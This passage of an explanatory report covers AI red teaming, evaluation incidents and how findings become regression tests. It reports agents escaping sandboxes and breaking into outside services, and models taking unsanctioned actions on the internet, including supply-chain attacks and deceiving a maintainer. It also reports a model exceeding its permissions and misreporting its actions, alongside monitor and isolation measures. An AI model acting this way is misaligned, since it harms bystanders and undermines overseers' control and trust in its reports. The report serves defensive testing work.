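In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to an outage of the service in early July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They had the service rebuilt and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's timeline dates both the rebuilt service and the agents' renewed internet access to 8 July.

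An ordinary penetration test of the sandbox might not have prevented this, because a few people with two weeks could easily miss flaws that a large number of agents found over several weeks. But testers could have skipped the search by assuming that the agents already controlled the installation service and checking what the agents could reach from there, as in the direct test of the email assistant's check on private files. The internet connection would then have been hard to overlook. Attacking the rebuilt service before restarting the evaluations would have been another chance to find flaws. These are inferences made with knowledge of which service failed.

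OpenAI now says it is building networks in which one compromised service can't open a route to the internet. It also says it is automating simulated attacks on its own isolation measures, which amounts to continuous penetration testing.

OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in evaluations where its more capable models use tools. Its monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

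A later incident tested the monitor more fairly. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed within minutes, and most of the delay came between the alarm and the shutdown.

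Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI revised its published account to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The agents' own records aren't fully reliable either. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

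### Two environments with the internet on

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own cyber evaluations. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

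A short program could find that sort of mistake without a skilled attacker. Before each run, it would try to contact an outside address from inside the environment, and cancel the run if it got an answer. Hindsight is less of a worry here than in the OpenAI case, because the program checks directly whether anything can get out, so nobody has to guess which of many settings will be wrong. But it would only catch a connection that was already open, and OpenAI's agents had to make their own.

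The UK's AISI also had an incident, between 25 and 28 July, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the internet connection was deliberate. According to OpenAI, AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes AISI's technical report, which describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs of two challenges. Some were aimed at real people. The most serious was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker corrupts software that others rely on. Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.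 Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* adds that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions, which came from 10 of the runs.

In this evaluation, AISI had chosen to leave an internet connection on and relied on an instruction for protection, so the relevant test was whether the agents would obey the instruction when disobeying might help. AISI's engineers had used AI models to search their research platform for misconfigurations, and AISI published a case study about that work on 7 July, but such a search would not have revealed a connection left on deliberately.

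AISI already had some evidence that the agents wouldn't keep to the rules. On 21 July, it announced that every model it had tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations, meaning it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four days later, the agents were acting on the real internet. It would have been bold to predict from these results that an agent would deceive a stranger, since that is very different from breaking a rule inside an exercise, even if the results look damning now.

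The email assistant's developers could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If they connect their test account to a working mail server, a successful attack could send the dummy files to a real person or, worse, let the assistant email people who never agreed to take part in the test.

### When a hole in the environment changes the score

AISI published an update on the security of its test environment on 1 October, including the work that remained. In December, it reported a different kind of fault, which affected what the test measured but put no outsider at risk.

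Zero Energy tested models on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A security company had helped AISI build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture.

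The difference between the Astra models and Sol is probably still real, if Sol had the same head start. The result doesn't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI will strengthen the isolation in its next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

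There is a good case for penetration-testing any environment that runs capable agents, to protect outsiders and to check that the exercise is as hard as its designers think. But the test has to treat the agents as the attackers, and it can't replace a simple connection check or evidence about how agents treat instructions.

### Attacks that AISI found in simulation

The safest way to test whether an agent will attack third parties is to simulate them. AISI did this before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that normally block hacking requests switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on simulated targets outside the agreed scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller sample. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), presumably because it covers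 different runs or counts different things.

A score for solving the hacking challenge would have missed most of this, because an agent can solve it with or without attacking a bystander. AISI instead recorded how far each run went. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) divides an attack into stages, the first two of which have no effect outside the exercise. Out-of-scope effects begin when the agent creates a fake identity. In some runs, Astra went on to deceive developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Recording the stage each run reached distinguishes an agent that considered an attack from one that carried it out, and could help a developer decide at which stage a safeguard should intervene.

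AISI also found that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. It would be hard to rank the models on this point, since asking is better than not asking, but Astra also attacked more often. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

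There is some reason to be cautious about the exact rates. AISI's staff defined the stages by reading the transcripts after the runs, so this wasn't a pure fixed-set evaluation. Some runs also used up their budget at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more completed attacks. AISI's main caveat is again that Astra may have suspected it was in a simulation.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rate as 48.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0 percent for Astra. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, because the situations differed. OpenAI had also been training its models against the behaviour that led to the break-in, which may have helped Astra more in a situation like the break-in than in AISI's. Someone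 who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have thought that Astra had learned to stay within its scope.

AISI's test also depended on earlier failures. AISI says information from past incidents helped it assess the model, and it calls finding unprecedented failures an urgent unsolved problem.

OpenAI released Astra despite these findings, but with safeguards designed to block such attacks. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them.

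### The release that OpenAI stopped

Unlike the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, OpenAI's internal tests in September 2026 led the company to withhold a model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra had recorded how the model worked as well as whether it finished. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and didn't always accurately report what it had done. To detect the second problem, a grader has to compare the model's report with a log of its actions. A grader that looks only at the finished work would miss it, and so would a user.

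Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that OpenAI didn't name. This suggests that comparing builds on the same tests contributed to the decision, but without knowing the tests or the rates, outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether red teamers found it first.

The model had improved in other respects. Mint reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a choice between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A test of task success would give a higher score for persistence but would not detect the unsafe or unauthorised actions that came with it.

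OpenAI got roughly this decision wrong with GPT-4o, and had since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. That promise may have made a difference, but so may the Hugging Face break-in and the public scrutiny that followed. The December results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, because Zero Energy measured how well the models could hack, not whether they would stay within limits or report honestly.

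| Case | Testing that missed it | Test that did detect it, or plausibly could have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Fixed sets without sycophancy cases; A/B test | Expert testers partly noticed; a sycophancy set or directed red teaming could have confirmed it |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Validation of the sandbox; ExploitGym's scorer | A penetration test that assumed the installation service was compromised, or monitoring of the runs, could have |
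| Claude models' access to three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Whatever checks preceded the evaluations | An automatic connection check before each run could have |
| Agents' actions on the live internet at AISI, July 2026 | Search for misconfigurations in the platform | A simulated run with imaginary bystanders could have |
| Head start in Zero Energy, reported December 2026 | Expert review of the network's architecture | A penetration test of the range from the intended starting point could have |
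| GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks, September 2026 | OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident | AISI's simulation did, before public release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's overreach and inaccurate reports, September 2026 | None known | OpenAI's internal safety tests did, before release |

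## How a finding becomes a regression test

After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. Programmers have long handled ordinary bugs this way, keeping the input that caused the failure and rerunning it whenever they change the program. This is harder with an AI model, because the model may fail on an input in one run and pass in the next. Developers may also train the model on the test cases.

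### From one bad draft to a set of cases

Suppose a red teamer sends the email assistant's developers a 23-message thread in which two colleagues quarrel about a late invoice. She had asked the assistant for a summary, but it also drafted a reply in the angrier colleague's voice. To judge whether a repair works, the developers need to know how often the failure occurred before it. They first rerun the thread 50 times on the same build, with a fresh copy of the inbox each time. The failure occurs in 14 runs, or 28 percent, so the true rate for this thread is probably between about 17 and 42 percent.

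The fresh inbox matters because one run can affect the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for developers, describes tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history of earlier attempts.

The developers then cut parts of the thread and rerun it to find which parts cause the failure. With a failure rate of 28 percent, they need about ten runs per cut, because if a cut had no effect, all ten would be clean only about 4 percent of the time. Suppose the names and the invoice make no difference, but the failure disappears if the thread has fewer than eight messages or no insult near the end. The developers now know roughly what triggers the failure, and they can store a version of the thread without the details of a real quarrel.

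They also have to decide whether the assistant broke a rule. No existing rule covers this case, so they write one. When asked for a summary, the assistant should give only a neutral summary, and it should draft replies only when asked, from the user's point of view. Anthropic recommends that two experts working separately should be able to reach the same verdict on whether an output passes, so the rule is too vague to test if they can't.

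The developers change one part of the system at a time to find the cause. Suppose the assistant's instructions include the line "suggest a next step where useful", and removing it reduces the failures to 2 in 50 runs. The line therefore causes most of the failures, but not all. The developers reword it and also train the model on examples of neutral summaries.

A test with only the original thread would be easy to pass for the wrong reason, so they write 30 variants, with quarrels between siblings or neighbours, among three people, or in which everyone is icily polite. They also add 15 harmless look-alikes, in which the assistant should do something that the repair might suppress. In one, the user asks for a sharp reply to a rude colleague. In another, a good summary has to mention that somebody was furious. Anthropic learned the value of such cases while testing Claude's decisions about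 when to search the web. Testing only questions that need a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic also included questions the model should answer from memory.

The developers also check the grader against outputs they have labelled by hand, including the original bad drafts and some good summaries. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench before a researcher found several faults, including a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95 percent. In a regression test, a grader that passes bad outputs is more dangerous than one that rejects good ones, because a suspiciously low score prompts someone to investigate and a pass does not.

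Finally, the testers keep 10 of the 30 variants to themselves. The people making the repair see the other 20 and may use them in training.

### Setting the limit

After the repair, the original thread fails in 0 of 50 runs. The old build would almost never have produced 50 clean runs, so the repair clearly had an effect. But the failure rate could still be as high as about 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. To lower that upper bound to 1 percent, the developers need 299 clean runs.

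This requirement will also reject many good builds. A build with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the developers will accept, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. They could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same upper bound. They should choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a single failure or keep adding runs until the figure looks good.

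These runs cover only the original thread. Even if the developers run each of the 10 held-out variants often enough to be confident about it, and all 10 are clean, the repair could still fail on up to about 26 percent of similar threads. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take 29 clean variants.

### When a test can demand zero failures

The assistant's other flaw, approving recipients by displayed name instead of address, needs a different kind of test. The developers save a forwarding request that pairs an approved name with an unapproved address, and submit it directly to the check on private files, bypassing the model. One run is enough to show whether the check handles that request correctly, so they can block any build that fails the test.

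*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that turns real incidents into regression tests. It records every call an agent makes to its model and tools. In a later test, it plays back some of the recorded answers and runs the rest of the system live. Developers can therefore replay the model's original bad request exactly and see whether the repaired tool blocks it. One of the six incidents in the experiment was an email addressed to too wide an audience, which a list of permitted recipients would have stopped.

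In all six cases, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used a simulated model, so this shows only that the method can work. They learned more by making 192 small alterations to the repaired code, of which the tests detected 51. None of the undetected alterations let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of them. Some changed code that the recorded input never reached, and others slightly moved a limit that the recorded value was already well beyond.

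Each recording tests only one input, so the email assistant's developers should add cases near the edge of the rule, such as an address one letter different from an approved address. Replaying an old request also doesn't show whether a new model would make it. The developers have to run the model itself to test that, and to test for the angry drafts.

### How developers store their findings

In OpenAI's DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before passing it to the image generator. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI tested this system by using red teamers' prompts as *seeds*, examples from which GPT-4 wrote a much larger set of similar prompts. GPT-4 also graded the results, checking that the language model either refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to comply with the policy.

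This gave OpenAI a test that it could repeat quickly and cheaply. The weakness is that GPT-4 both produced the test set and graded the results. If it failed to classify some kind of request as harmful, it might both leave that kind out of the set and let it through when grading. It also graded the rewritten request, not the picture, so the test couldn't detect a harmful image that came from an innocent-looking request.

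An exploit found in one model can be stored and used to test others, so that developers don't repeat the mistake, according to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*. NVIDIA stores attacks in garak, a free tool that tests a language model for more than 120 categories of weakness. Reusing attacks is sensible, but those that worked on a weak model often fail on a stronger one, as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena showed, so we may learn little when a resistant model passes.

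*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,876 red-team tasks and 2,806 harmless ones for AI agents, set in simulated versions of Gmail, PayPal, Slack and other services. A program had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent, such as one based on GPT-5.1, and the researchers stored a selection of the successful attacks. Testers can reset each simulated service to exactly the same state before every run, as regression testing requires.

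Each red-team task has its own hand-designed automatic judge, which checks what has changed in the simulated service, such as whether a payment went through. Agents built with two popular toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it in their final message, so a judge that checked only that message would have passed them.

The stored attacks that relied on hidden instructions succeeded 17.7 percent of the time against the most resistant agent and 55.7 percent against the least resistant. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to agents similar to the one the attacks were written for. Good tests also take a lot of work. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months, or 2.4 hours per task, including the work on the platform.

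### Running the tests on every build

Anthropic says that an agent should pass nearly all of a regression suite, so that any drop in the pass rate signals that something has broken. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate, but once the agent passes most of them, they can move into the regression suite. A saturated set can still show when a later build gets worse, even though it can no longer measure progress.

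Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and running automated tests whenever the agent or its model changes. It argues that so few tasks are enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. A mature product needs more, as Anthropic found with its coding agent, Claude Code.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. One was a new line in the agent's instructions that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and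 Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. On a suite of 50 tasks, a drop of that size would be one or two tasks, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Another cause was a bug. Anthropic had meant to clear an agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the agent went on losing its reasoning on every later turn, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. To catch it, a stored test would have had to imitate a user who leaves for an hour and then sends several messages, which nobody had apparently thought to do. (The third cause was a deliberate choice to make the agent think less by default, which Anthropic reversed.)

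Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, because one of its internal experiments had made a bug harder to reproduce.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a new build. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed suite, including past failures, whenever the model, the prompts, the ranking of retrieved documents or much of the document collection changes. The suite would check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, and would not require identical text. This suits the email assistant, since two good summaries of the same quarrel may be worded differently.

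When a company rents its model, the provider may change it without announcing a new version. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose "compatibility gates", checks that block an update until it meets the customer's standards. But a customer can block an update only if the old version is still available. If it isn't, running the regression suite every night would at least show that something had changed.

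### Comparing two builds case by case

Suppose the email assistant's suite has grown to 400 cases. The old build passes 340 of them and the new one 352, so the score rises from 85 to 88 percent.

| | New build passes | New build fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old build passed | 331 | 9 |
| Old build failed | 21 | 39 |

The new build fixed 21 cases and broke 9. Those 9 are negative flips, and they don't show up in the score, which improved by three points. The developers should read each one, because forwarding a single private folder could matter more than writing 21 better letters.

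*McNemar's exact test* shows whether the overall improvement could easily be luck. It ignores the 370 cases on which the builds agree. If the update made no difference to the overall pass rate, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Writing C(30, k) for the number of ways to choose k cases out of 30, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 is

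2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 9)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.043

This is just under the conventional 0.05 limit. If the developers ignored the pairing and compared 340 out of 400 with 352 out of 400, they would get a probability of about 0.21 and might conclude that nothing had changed. The calculation assumes independent cases, so it would be too optimistic if many of the 21 were variants of one thread.

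McNemar's test compares gains with losses, so it shouldn't be used to decide whether the losses are acceptable. If 9 cases had improved and 9 had got worse, the test would show no evidence of a change in the pass rate, even though 18 cases had changed. It also can't show which of the 9 losses are real. If the developers ran each case only once, some of the losses will be due to chance, and they should rerun all 9 cases on both builds.

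Chance failures become a nuisance when a suite is large. If a suite has 2,000 cases and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on any run, whatever the build, about 20 will fail on each new build even when nothing has got worse. Developers who investigate all of them will waste a lot of time, and they may eventually stop taking failures seriously.

A standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000025. That is too strict for this purpose. If the angry-draft failure returned in full, going from 0 of 50 runs on the old build to 14 of 50 on the new one, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would give a probability of 0.000042, which is above the limit, so the developers would ignore the failure.

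They could instead rerun each failed case ten times and investigate only those that fail at least twice more. A case with a 1 percent failure rate has a 0.4 percent chance of failing that often in the reruns, so most builds would produce no false alarms. A case that now fails 28 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance, but there is only a 28 percent chance that it fails the first run and is rerun at all.

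Grouping related cases makes regressions easier to notice. If all 30 quarrel threads now fail 28 percent of the time, a single run of each will almost certainly produce several failures, and the developers will notice the pattern. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier argument that developers should look for regressions in "slices", groups of related cases on which the model does uniformly well or badly. Results from a single case are too erratic, and an average over the whole suite can hide a problem. A poorly chosen slice, such as one that mixes quarrels with calendar invitations, could hide it too.

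### What studies of updates have found

Researchers studied negative flips before chatbots became popular. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) defined the *negative flip rate* for image recognition as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. By that definition, the email assistant's rate is 9 out of 400, or 2.25 percent. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found that negative flips were common in language tasks even after very small changes to a model's training.

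*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the problem better known. It reports that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0 percent in the March 2023 version to 51.1 percent in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all 1,000 composite, so it scored close to the 50 percent a model would get by always giving the same answer.

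The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step, and the June version had stopped doing so. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6 percent. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come from ignoring the instruction, not necessarily from worse arithmetic. Developers who saw only the score could easily have mistaken the cause.

Later work suggests that small updates aren't necessarily safer. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) report negative flip rates above 60 percent for some updates and tasks, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Their additional training reduced the flips, in one case by about 40 percent. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to security by also counting cases where an update makes a model less robust to attack.

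A flip can also happen by chance in a single run. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked four small open-weight models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference was larger than the models' normal variation. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, doing reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. The paper gives higher counts elsewhere (321 better and 270 worse, or about 16 and 14 percent), but the gains and losses nearly cancel out either way.

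Cacioli also checked what a single run of each question would have shown. That run would have flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25 percent) had not reliably changed. It would also have missed 179 of the 425 that had. This supports rerunning any case that flips, although the rerun can't recover changes the first run missed. The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics, and Qwen3, another new model, did worse in law, though chance could explain Qwen3's total number of losses.

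In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after six updates of open-weight models. All six updates raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 points, but each also caused some of these errors, called negative flips. One question asks what a teacher earns in a week if she gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model answered correctly, but the new one calculated her pay for only 13 classes, apparently because it counted one weekday instead of five.

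The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and for code, adding a measure of how differently the two models rated the same answer often helped. But no signal worked best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear improvement, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they highlight. The gains were limited because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

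Sheng and Lu calculate the negative flip rate as a share of the cases that the old model got right, whereas Yan and colleagues use all cases. The email assistant's 9 flips would be 2.6 percent by Sheng and Lu's definition and 2.25 percent by Yan and colleagues' definition. If the old model had passed only 40 of the 400 cases, the first rate would rise to 22.5 percent and the second would stay the same.

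The models in both 2026 studies have at most 9 billion parameters and are much weaker than today's leading models, so the rates may not apply to those models. Comparing individual cases is still necessary, because a rising average can hide losses in a model of any size.

### Learning the wording and not the lesson

The most serious problem with a stored test is that a build can learn to pass it and still have the fault. If the developers train the assistant on the 20 quarrels they have, it might learn to write neutral summaries when two people insult each other by email, but still take sides when the user pastes in a quarrel from a chat app.

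NVIDIA warns that developers can patch a model against public test prompts or train on them, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model is secure, though a low score still reveals a weakness. NVIDIA reports no experiment on how often this happens. The closest evidence is that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weak against new AgentDojo attacks, and that GPT-6 Astra overstepped in AISI's simulation after a clean result in OpenAI's own test. Both models may have learned the known cases too narrowly. However, the new AgentDojo attacks may have been stronger, and differences between the two Astra tests could also explain its results.

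Held-out variants let developers check directly whether a repair fixes the general problem. Suppose the repaired assistant passes all 300 runs of the 20 variants the developers used, but fails 12 of 150 runs of the 10 variants the testers kept back. All 12 failures come from the two variants that involve a quarrel in a chat app, so the repair worked for emails but did not fix the general problem.

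This check becomes less useful each time the developers act on its results. Once they know about the two chat quarrels, they will repair those too, and the testers will need new ones. Even if the developers see only a pass or fail, they may keep a repair that passed by luck. If each of five worthless repairs has a 20 percent chance of passing, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. Someone who hasn't seen the original variants should write the held-out ones, since a person (or GPT-4, in the case of DALL-E 3) who writes both sets may overlook the same things in each.

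A fresh search after each repair can find failures that no variant covers. A red teamer who knows what the developers changed can spend an afternoon looking for ways around it, perhaps by trying voice messages or asking for a summary in the form of a poem. This is probably the best of the remedies for checking whether the fault is gone, and it supplies new cases for the suite. It also takes the most effort, and its results are hard to compare between builds because they depend on who searches. A small team could reasonably save it for serious failures and major updates, and rely on held-out variants the rest of the time.

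Restricting access to the stored cases slows the problem but does not detect it. It keeps the cases out of training data. It also makes them harder for attackers to copy, which is why Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict access control. NVIDIA advises telling a model's owner about an exploit first, so the owner has a chance to fix it.

The people fixing a problem need to see some of the test cases, so not all of them can be held out. A company that rents its model also has to send all its held-out prompts to the provider's servers to run the test, so it relies on the provider not to train on them.

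The email assistant's developers should retire a test case if they remove the feature it tests or change the rule behind it, and reword it if it has leaked. A case that every build has passed for two years may still be worth keeping if it takes few resources to run, because the next build could bring the failure back.
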